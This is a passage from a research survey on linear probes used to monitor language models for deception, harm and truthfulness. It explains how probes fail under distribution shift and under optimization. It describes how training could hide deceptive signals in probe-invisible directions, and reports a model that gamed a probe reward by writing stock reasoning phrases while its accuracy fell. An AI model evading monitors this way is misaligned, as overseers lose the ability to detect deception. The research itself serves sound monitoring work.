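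Return to the original two classes and suppose that the noise is equal in all directions, so that w lies along the line between the class means. Further training turns that line by an angle θ but keeps its length and its midpoint. The distance between the classes along w shrinks from 4 to 4cos θ while the noise along w stays at 1, so

AUROC = Φ(4cos θ/√2).

A 30-degree rotation lowers AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993. At 60 degrees, AUROC is 0.92 and recall at the original threshold is 84%. At 90 degrees, AUROC is 0.5, and beyond that the probe ranks deceptive answers below honest ones.

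The cosine falls slowly as the angle grows from zero, so moderate turns do little damage. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models that developers had trained further from those bases. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the original test suite changed by no more than 0.03.

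The old probes did somewhat better in these measurements than the formula predicts. On the version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from a stronger model's reasoning, a newly fitted probe reached an AUROC of 0.930. Given the measured turn of 35 degrees, the formula predicts 0.886 for the old probe, which scored 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available class separation, while the formula predicted 82% to 86%. This may be because w differs from the line between the means, so that part of the turn was perpendicular to w. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four numbers.

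Those turns were unrelated to the probe. Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and most of them turned by similar amounts. Training against a probe is different because it penalizes separation of the classes along w but not perpendicular to it. If the model needs to distinguish deception from honesty to keep a lie consistent, it can avoid the penalty by turning the direction that separates them toward 90 degrees from w.

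Some indirect evidence suggests that directions can turn quickly. In Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's experiments with small transformers, the weight changes that most helped a task became substantially different within 100 training steps. They also took a single gradient step on a model with half a billion parameters and compared the resulting change in activations with a steering vector built from true and false statements. The cosine between the two was 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Ordinary training can therefore move activations partly along a direction that people use to represent truth, although Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko call this result preliminary.

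A probe can also fail when the concept direction stays the same but the noise changes. Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ = t + n and h₂ = n + e, where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, n is noise with standard deviation 1, and e is noise with standard deviation 0.2. Logistic regression learns a score close to h₁ − h₂, which cancels n and gives an AUROC of almost 1. If training reverses the sign of n in the second entry, the same score becomes t + 2n − e, and AUROC falls to 0.76. The average of h₂ is the same in both classes, so a difference-of-means probe uses only h₁, and its AUROC stays at 0.92.

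### A confound stops tracking the property

Suppose a truth probe's score is

0.2t + 2s + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1 and s is a feature of style, +1 for a formal statement and −1 for a casual one. In the training data, s matches t 90% of the time. Most true statements score near 2.2 and most false ones near −2.2, and AUROC is about 0.92.

If every statement is formal, s is always +1 and carries no information about truth. The probe's scores center on 2.2 for true statements and 1.8 for false ones, and AUROC falls to about 0.61. At a threshold of 0, the probe labels 99% of true statements and 96% of false ones as true. If style reverses so that s is the opposite of t 90% of the time, AUROC is 0.12, far worse than guessing.

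Changing a statement's style from casual to formal raises the probe's score by 4, while changing the statement from false to true raises it by 0.4. Optimization, whether by selection or gradient training, will therefore favor formal style until nearly all outputs are formal and the variation in style that the probe's accuracy depended on is gone.

Real probes can have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes for a concept can classify accurately while relying entirely on spurious correlations. Marks and Tegmark deliberately trained a probe on a confound, text probability, using nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. The probe accurately classified statements about Spanish vocabulary, because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset. It did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where the correlation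 was negative. Adding "not" is enough to reverse the correlation. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

Negation also shows how a confound can make the truth direction appear to rotate. At one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for negated statements. They suggest that the activations encode both truth and a second feature, such as a close association between the city and the country. Suppose the two features have equal strength. In plain statements, the second feature is higher when the statement is true, so the difference between the class means is (2, 2). In negated statements, it is lower when the statement is true, so the difference is (2, −2). These vectors are perpendicular because their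 dot product is 4 − 4 = 0, although neither feature has changed direction. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the second feature's contribution, and in their experiments it improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets.

A probe can also fail when every feature is familiar. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which one concept appeared with a second during training and with a third only in the test. A probe for the first concept can do well in training by tracking the second, then fail on the new combination. Similarly, a probe could fail on text that combines a familiar topic, tone and kind of lie if the training set never combined all three. Their language-model experiments did not test this, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

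### The property moves where the training data never varied

Suppose every training activation has the same component k along a unit vector u. Adding cu to the weights w changes every training score by ck, and subtracting ck from the bias b cancels the change. Probes with different values of c therefore fit the training data equally well, but they give different scores to an activation that moves along u. With the usual penalty on large weights, training gives w no component along u. If the training activations vary slightly along u, but not in a way that helps separate the classes, that component is close to zero.

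Training data often leaves a linear probe unconstrained in many directions. Tsatsos fitted a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on 450 prompts, with one activation of 4,096 numbers for each. Once their mean is subtracted, the 450 activations can vary in at most 449 independent directions, so the data did not constrain the probe in at least 3,647 others.

Suppose that in training, deceptive and honest answers center on +2 and −2 along a first direction, with unit noise, and are all 0 along a second. The probe puts all its weight on the first direction. Further training then moves both classes to −2 along the first direction and centers them on +2 and −2 along the second, again with unit noise. The old probe now gives both classes the same distribution of scores, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its recall at a threshold of 0 is 2.3%. A new probe that reads the second direction has an AUROC of 0.998. The old probe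 fails much as it would after a 90-degree turn, but here no analysis of the training activations could have shown that the second direction would matter.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define a probe-invisible subspace, the set of directions in which activations can move without changing any of the scores in a given collection of probes. For a single probe on 4,096-dimensional activations, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions, and for 16 probes it still has at least 4,080. It includes directions that varied in the probes' training data but were uninformative, as well as directions that never varied. A loss based only on the probes' scores has zero gradient along all of these directions. If another part of training rewards deceptive behavior, the activations can encode the information that behavior needs along these directions without increasing that loss.

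Leaving the weights unregularized does not solve the problem. Suppose the training activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, and the class means differ there by 0.001, by chance. The formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) gives that direction a weight of 0.001/0.0001 = 10. If later training moves an activation by 1 unit in that direction, its score changes by 10, for reasons unrelated to the property. With regularization, the score would not respond to that movement at all.

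### When a new probe can read the property

If all activations shift or rotate in the same way, the property stays readable. Suppose every activation h becomes h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix. Lee and Kondor point out that an equivalent probe always exists. It has weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b′ = b − w′·c, and it gives every input the same score as before. In the shift of −4 above, the weights stay the same and the offset rises by 4.

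They also prove that if two models give identical output scores for every input, their final-layer activations must differ only by an invertible map of this form, provided the activations span the whole space and the output matrix has full rank. Training that left the outputs unchanged therefore could not hide a property from every linear probe of the final layer. But safety probes often read earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

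No such map exists if training gives deceptive answers the same activations as honest ones. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that gives the exact condition for linear probes. If the two classes have the same mean activation, no score of the form w·h + b achieves a lower expected loss than a constant, under logistic or any other convex loss. So when only the deceptive answers' activations shift, a new linear probe will work if the class means still differ in some other direction.

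Activations can still carry the information when the two classes have equal means. If the activation h centers on +3 for half the deceptive answers, −3 for the other half and 0 for the honest ones, both classes have mean 0 and a linear probe fails, but h² separates them well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes more generally that a failed linear probe may only show that the structure is hard to recover linearly. On a task that compared features of different tokens, Lee and Kondor raised AUROC by 17 to 20 percentage points by adding a quadratic term to the probe.

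When a confound breaks, it is harder to predict how much a new probe would help. If the activations contain no better evidence of truth than the weak signal in the example, 0.2t with unit noise, then no new probe can exceed an AUROC of 0.61 once style is fixed. The original fit would normally have given a strong truth signal a large weight, since style matched truth only 90% of the time. If style had matched truth in every training example, the fit could not have separated the two, because the data would never have varied along t − s. A strong truth signal might then have gone unused, and new examples that separate style from truth would allow a much better probe.

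Refitting a linear probe often works after a passive shift. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one task largely failed to separate correct from incorrect answers on another. Linear probes fitted separately on each distribution still performed well, so the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

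Linear readouts are limited when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. Several combinations of concepts can then produce nearly the same activation, and a boundary that is flat in the space of concepts can become curved in the space of activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions. In their simulations with up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was 83% accurate on new combinations. A nonlinear method given the true concept directions reached about 97%, and one that learned them reached 92%.

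A new probe can also be accurate when the property it predicts accounts for little of the variation in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish such representations, in which the property is one linear readout among many, from those in which it accounts for most of the variation. They tested a pretrained image model on drawings of people and animals. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the objects' positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers applied probes trained on one drawing style to another, the average correlation between predicted and actual positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. The scale of the predictions was so far off that, without recalibration, they were much worse than guessing the average position every time.

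## How well do probes transfer before anyone optimizes against them?

Probes often lose accuracy on new data even when nobody is optimizing against them. A different kind of lie, an unusual writing style or a routine update to the model can cause this. These failures show how much of a probe's accuracy depends on its training distribution. Most of the evidence concerns deception probes.

### From one kind of deception to another

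Many deception probes follow the design of *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers presented simple factual statements as a model's own answers, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They then used logistic regression on the activations to predict which instruction the model had received. The answer's wording is the same in both cases, so the probe cannot use it to predict the label.

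*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a further precaution, which is to leave the last five tokens of each answer out of the training data. This is meant to capture the intention to deceive rather than the falsehood itself. For example, the data might include the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that make the statement true or false.

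The original probes transferred well, scoring above 0.96 AUROC on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on an evaluation (sandbagging). But they sometimes flagged honest answers, and later work found that they often flagged fiction and role-play too.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and each of the other factors explained less than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71%.

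Over ten deception datasets, the default instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 on Gemma 2 9B. The best single alternative, chosen using a few held-out examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset in hindsight gave 0.797. The largest gain was on part of MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to contradict what they believe, where instructions about lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

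Some of the hindsight gain is probably luck, because the researchers picked the highest scores from 23 instruction pairs on the same data they reported. In separate synthetic tests, though, targeted probes often beat the default when the type of deception was known in advance. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained much better evidence than the default or targeted probes used.

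Sachin Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found even worse transfer in Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used three datasets: answers to factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, role-played deception, and examples from MASK. Each had 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. On the factual questions, probes scored at least 0.998 at every model size. The AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model were:

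| Training data | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

The probe for factual lies has an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing the sign of every score would turn it into 0.853, so the probe does pick up something that differs between honest and deceptive answers, but it usually gives the honest ones higher deception scores. A confound, such as formal style in the earlier example, would have this effect if its correlation with deception reversed between datasets.

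### Is the probe detecting deception or the instruction?

The confound may be the instruction to lie. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers to factual questions, the model was told to lie but answered correctly. Kumar scored these answers separately from the successful lies. On the 27-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 1.000 for the lies and 0.998 for the correct answers, and on the 4-billion-parameter model it was 0.998 and 0.999.

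The probe therefore cannot be detecting whether the answer is false. It could be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or a trace of the instruction in the activations. Kumar thinks the second explanation is more likely. The distinction matters because a model that deceives for its own reasons would have no such instruction in its prompt.

Kumar also concludes that no single direction encodes deception, but one of the tests for this is weak. That test uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Kumar fitted a probe to the activations' projections onto the top component alone. Its AUROC was between 0.609 and 0.804, depending on the model, while a probe using five components scored at least 0.908.

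However, a logistic-regression probe on the full activation also uses only one direction, w, and these probes scored at least 0.998, so one direction is enough within a dataset. The test shows only that this direction differs from the one along which the activations vary most, and that variation might reflect the topic or length of the answer. The failures to transfer between datasets are better evidence against a universal deception direction.

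### Selecting the components that transfer

A probe that fails on a new dataset may have used the wrong features even though its training data contained better ones. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training a probe on role-played deception and applying it to three other datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm insider trading, 0.706 when it wrote a report about its trades, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

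They then computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations and searched for a subset that would transfer better. The search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, fitting the probe's weights on role-play data each time. With an average of 15 components, AUROC on the trading reports rose from 0.706 to 0.929. With 14, AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. For the third dataset, the search ended with 8 components.

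The search used labels from the new datasets, which a developer facing an unknown kind of deception would not have. Yoo and Skapars tested each selection on examples that the search had not seen, so the gains are not just overfitting. The result shows that a transferable direction existed in the role-play data, but not that anyone could have found it from that data alone.

Two obvious ways to choose components that transfer well failed. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations. The components that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the new dataset did not reliably work either. When Yoo and Skapars fitted weights for them on role-play data, the resulting probe did worse than guessing on sandbagging.

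A third method worked better and needed no target labels. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on it, described how they differed and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 top-rated components gave an AUROC of 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

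### How much variety the training data needs

Adding more kinds of examples is the usual remedy for poor transfer. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured when it helps, using probes trained on Gemma 3 27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The probes score each token linearly and give some tokens more weight than others. Each property covers several kinds of conversation. For example, a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, drifting off topic, or contradicting a document the user supplied.

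Probes learned any one kind of conversation quickly. With synthetic data, they typically made half of their eventual gain after 7 to 11 examples of that kind. How well they transferred to other kinds depended on what they were detecting. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the others had a median AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. With real conversations, the figures fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

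A probe for high-stakes situations may therefore need only a few kinds of example. A probe for instruction-following needs examples of nearly every kind it will encounter, and a large dataset that omits one may not help much. Judging by the transfer failures above, deception seems more like instruction-following, although Checkervarty did not test it. Developers can list the kinds of deception they know about, but optimization may lead a model to a kind they did not list.

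### Wording and style

A change in writing style can disrupt a probe even when the kind of deception stays the same. Kumar asked the Gemma models to answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, formal academic prose and sarcasm, and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on plain answers to factual questions had a mean AUROC of 0.485, no better than guessing.

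Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four. Its mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse and that style augmentation can fix it.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of augmentation, because the original probe read layer 27 and the augmented one read layer 34. Without augmentation, a probe at layer 34 scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore occurred without augmentation. Kumar attributes the difference between the two unaugmented probes to the layer, but a similar rise on the smaller model, from 0.78 to 0.92, suggests the two evaluations may have differed in other ways too.

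Augmentation still helped at a fixed layer, particularly with sarcasm, where AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932. But every deceptive example still came from an instruction to lie, so the augmented probe may only have learned to detect that instruction more reliably across styles.

Harmfulness probes can also depend heavily on wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, and that simple word-count classifiers performed as well. Tsatsos checked for this using XSTest, whose prompts use alarming words in both safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes in that test scored 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.73.

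On prompts from another benchmark, the probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They detected more than individual words, but they were partly detecting whether a request sounded harmful.

### Improbable statements

In the examples so far, better training data could often have produced a better probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a case where the activations themselves became less informative in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured the perplexity of each altered dataset, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that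 the model gives each token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Haller and colleagues found that truth probes became less accurate as the perplexity of the statements rose, in all four model families they tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes scored at least 0.96 on simple unaltered statements, and their scores fell steadily as the statements were altered to be less probable. The probes were trained and tested on the altered statements, so a mismatch between training and test data cannot explain the decline. The decline also occurred on questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary multiple-choice test.

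Automatic rewriting may have garbled some of the statements, which would explain part of the drop in accuracy. The rest is harder to fix than a rotated direction or a broken confound, because neither a linear probe nor a small neural network recovered the original accuracy when fitted to the new activations. Optimization that pushes a model toward improbable text could weaken a truth probe in the same way.

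### Length

A probe can also fail on long prompts because of how it combines its scores for individual tokens. The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini averaged its scores over all tokens, so it missed nearly every attack inside a very long prompt.

They also tested a version that used the same kind of linear probe but replaced the average with a running one. At each token j, it computed

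m_j = 0.5 · s_j + 0.5 · m_(j−1),

where s_j is the probe's score for that token, and it used the highest value of m anywhere in the prompt. Suppose ten consecutive tokens score 4 and another 99,990 score 0. The ordinary average is 0.0004, but the running average peaks at almost 4.

This change reduced the share of attacks missed in long prompts from 99.1% to 1.7%. The linear scores for individual tokens were therefore still useful, but averaging had hidden them. However, taking a maximum over many tokens creates more chances for a false positive. The false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 13.6% on long, harmless prompts and from 8% to 75% on harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

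Nonlinear probes achieved a better balance. One that learned how much weight to give each token missed 88% of the long attacks when trained only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced this to 1.3% but made training about 22 times as expensive. Another design, which took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3% without any long prompts in its training data. No single method was best on every test, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

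### The choice of layer

A probe might fail on a new dataset because the model represents that kind of deception at a different depth. Kumar tested this by retraining each probe on its original data at the layer that works best for the target dataset. Mean AUROC between datasets fell from 0.711 to 0.663 on the 12-billion-parameter model and from 0.602 to 0.574 on the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that layer mismatch doesn't explain the poor transfer.

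However, the starting figures conflict with the paper's transfer results. The six cross-dataset AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model in the table above average 0.418, not 0.602, and the corresponding average for the 12-billion-parameter model is 0.575, not 0.711. Relative to these lower averages, matching the layers would have improved AUROC by 0.16 and 0.09, respectively. Either way, the retrained probes still scored far below the near-perfect levels that probes achieved on their own datasets, so layer choice is at most part of the problem.

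Natarajan and colleagues found that layer choice had only a small effect, but this is also inconclusive because they compared just three layers, all in the middle or later part of the network. Kumar's results on new styles suggest that the choice can matter a great deal. On the 27-billion-parameter model, layers 27 and 34 gave very different results on new styles, even though nearly every layer may look equally good on clean data, where AUROC is close to its maximum. A developer who picks a layer by its accuracy on clean data could easily pick one that transfers poorly.

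### Model size

It isn't clear whether probes transfer better or worse on larger models. In Kumar's first style test, mean AUROC was 0.652 on the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion. Kumar suggests larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more. But in the later test, the larger model showed no disadvantage: probes without augmentation scored 0.916 on unseen styles at 4 billion parameters and 0.921 at 27 billion.

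Kumar also argues that different kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow, but the average AUROC between datasets doesn't fall steadily with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, it was 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42. Only the largest model stands out, and with four models from a single family, that could easily be a peculiarity of that model.

A model's size can affect a probe's accuracy without affecting how the probe transfers. Checkervarty found that probes were less accurate on smaller models, and that no probe could learn to recognize instruction-following on a 1-billion-parameter model. Yet instruction-following needed the most training data on every model where probes could learn it. For truth probes, Haller and colleagues found signs that representations in larger Llama models might be more sensitive to improbable wording, which is another reason not to assume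 that scale will fix poor transfer.

### Later versions of the same model

Developers update models often, and refitting every probe each time takes work. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how well probes work after an update if they aren't refitted. Duan fitted linear probes on six layers of two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models and tested the same probes on the new activations.

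Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered probe AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, caused a drop that large in 43% of cases. Combining LoRA with a quantized model did so in 54%. About one probe in seven fell below an AUROC of 0.70 after fine-tuning.

How well a probe held up depended as much on the property it detected as on the update. Across all twelve updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a large drop, but only 8% of the probes for requests that should be refused did. Two of the updates with personal-information data directly trained the models to handle such text differently, which may explain part of the gap. The practical damage was also greater than the drop in AUROC suggests. For high-stakes situations, median AUROC fell by only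 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

These losses were mostly repairable. In a sample of 42 cases, probes refitted on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running both versions of the model on the same prompts, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. The updates had therefore moved the information without destroying it, much like the invertible maps described earlier.

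Duan's results look worse than Tsatsos's, whose harmfulness probes lost almost no performance when developers turned base models into chat or reasoning models. But the two studies agree where they overlap. Both trained probes on XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probe, which detects requests that should be refused, was the most stable of Duan's four. Tsatsos also chose the best layer and averaged over a prompt's last eight tokens, while Duan used fixed layers and only the final token.

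The choice of token may matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on base models and their further-trained versions. At the tokens of the text itself, moving a probe between versions reduced the separation between classes by at most 0.15 on average at any depth, in units of the within-class spread of scores. If the classes start 2 units apart, that loss lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90. At the final token, where the model forms its answer, further training made authorship harder to read in four of six model families, even for probes fitted and tested on the same version.

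The training method also affects how far concepts move. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and programming, either by imitating example solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct ones. For seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, they measured the distance between the mean activations of positive and negative examples before and after training. Imitation brought the means closer together for several concepts, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the distances. Adding a KL penalty to imitation gave results in between.

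In one run with a KL penalty, the distance for refusal shrank to 87% of its original value. If the spread stayed the same, the AUROC of a probe whose classes began 4 units apart would drop only from 0.998 to 0.993, but that of a probe whose classes began 2 units apart would drop from 0.92 to 0.89. Elcock and colleagues did not measure the spread or test frozen probes, so these AUROC values only illustrate a possible effect. Tsatsos found even smaller movements in models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, which is too little change to test whether a probe survives it.

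In these studies, the reward depended on correct answers and did not favor any change in the model's probe score, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning is safe for probes in general.

### A probe that is refitted during training

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that uses a linear probe to predict how likely a model is to solve a problem. The method is designed on the assumption that the probe will become outdated. Training subtracts the probe's prediction from the actual reward, so a correct answer to a hard problem counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. The prediction serves as a baseline for the reward, and the model is not trained to raise or lower it.

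Training moves the activations and also changes the quantity the probe predicts, because a problem the model used to solve 30% of the time may become one it solves 70% of the time. A frozen probe would then predict the old success rate even if the activations stayed still. Choi and colleagues therefore refit the probe at every step on a mixture of new and recent attempts, and its predictions stayed about equally accurate throughout training. They did not report results for a frozen probe, so we don't know how quickly one would have failed.

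The model answers each problem twice, and the probe uses the activations from one answer to predict the baseline for the other, so an answer's own activations do not set its baseline. Without this separation, the average score on a set of mathematics tests fell from 50.1 to 40.7, so refitting alone was not enough to make the probe's output safe to use in training.

### What passive failure says about optimization

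A failure on ordinary data can point to an error that optimization could exploit. If deceptive answers pass a probe when a model writes like a pirate, best-of-N can select pirate answers and reinforcement learning can make them more common. But a low AUROC doesn't establish that such answers exist, because AUROC would also be low if an unusual style made honest answers look deceptive. That would cause false alarms without helping deceptive answers pass. Recall on deceptive answers at the monitor's threshold is more informative.

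Good transfer is weaker evidence that a probe will survive optimization. Suppose an update moves a 4,096-dimensional activation a fixed distance in a random direction. The probe's score typically changes by 1/√4096, or 1/64, as much as it would if the activation moved the same distance along the probe's weight vector w. Real updates are not uniformly random, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Still, a probe can survive a large passive shift because most of the movement is perpendicular to w, while training against the probe pushes activations along w.

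Kramár and colleagues found that a probe robust to one change in its inputs may not be robust to another, even when no one optimizes against it. Their chosen nonlinear probe reduced misses on long prompts from 99% to 3%. But when a language model rewrote each attack as part of a story, that probe missed 42% of the attacks, only slightly fewer than the 48% missed by the simple linear probe. An attacker who could see the probe's scores and keep trying would have a further advantage.

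Probe failures that occur without optimization against the probe also provide little evidence about whether a new probe would work after such optimization. In most of the studies above, the classes were still separable in the activations, and refitting or realignment restored the lost accuracy. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for making the activations for honest and deceptive answers alike, but training against a probe does. Duan's realignment could miss such a change, because a map fitted on ordinary prompts would capture how activations moved in general, not what happened to those for deceptive answers.

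## What happens when a model is rewarded for its probe score?

In two studies, rewarding a model for its probe score had opposite effects. In one, a small model's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while its answers to arithmetic puzzles got much worse. In the other, a larger model made fewer factual errors, and the probes still worked on it afterward. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but other experiments narrow down the explanations.

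### Selecting answers with a probe

Early work used probe scores to choose among finished answers, without training the model that wrote them. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, targeted sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They labeled about 400 examples and used four-fifths of them to fit a linear probe. The probe read the activations of a reward model as it processed an answer, and the probe's score S lowered the usual reward R:

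adjusted reward = R − λS.

They set λ so that the second term varied about three-quarters as much as the first.

A separate language model, OpenChat-3.5, then commented on 300 poems for users who claimed to like or dislike each one. GPT-4 judged how often each claim made the comment more positive than one written without the claim, and Papadatos and Freedman measured sycophancy as the difference between the two rates. When they picked the best of up to 32 comments by the original reward, sycophancy increased with the number of comments, but it decreased when they used the adjusted reward. With a second reward model, even the original reward reduced sycophancy, and the probe penalty reduced it further.

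This put little pressure on the probe, since best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from ordinary sampling.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, compared using a probe for selection with using the same probe as a reward. The main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters), solved Countdown puzzles, in which it must write an equation that uses each of three or four given numbers exactly once and equals a target. A short program, the verifier, checks the equation, so the true accuracy is always known.

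They first trained the model for 100 updates with the verifier's score as the reward. They then fitted a logistic-regression probe to predict whether the next answer would be correct, using the layer-16 activation at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The probe's AUROC on held-out puzzles was 0.98.

Selecting answers by their score worked well. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers to each puzzle raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. The same method added 8.6 points on a model three times larger. When the smaller model answered only if the score cleared a high cutoff, it attempted about half the puzzles and got 98% of those right.

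### The score becomes the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model with the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer as the reward. They logged the verifier's score but did not use it. Run A started from the model already trained with the verifier, which had supplied the probe's training data. Run B started from an earlier version that had only learned to imitate example solutions.

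| Update | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the reward looked harmless for the first 20 updates. Between updates 30 and 60, the probe score jumped from 0.55 to 0.95 and the verifier's score fell by more than a quarter. Run B went wrong almost immediately, perhaps because its starting model's activations were already outside the probe's training distribution. Both runs would have looked successful to anyone who watched only the probe score.

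Yeung and Ramaswamy call the verifier's figures accuracy, but these appear to be average scores, which include 0.1 for each well-formed wrong answer. If every wrong answer in run A was well formed, a final score of 0.32 means about 25% of answers were correct. That fits their separate test, in which run A's first-answer accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. Run B's fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. The damage was therefore somewhat worse than the table suggests.

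### What the model learned to write

To explain the failure, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted stock features of careful reasoning in each output, such as "let me," "step by step," numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. An output could have zero to seven of these markers. They compared run B's final model with the verifier-trained model whose outputs were used to train the probe.

The average marker count rose from 2.0 in the verifier-trained model to 4.3 in run B's model. The share of outputs with at least three markers rose from 15% to 100%. The correlation between marker count and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. For the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, one output gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

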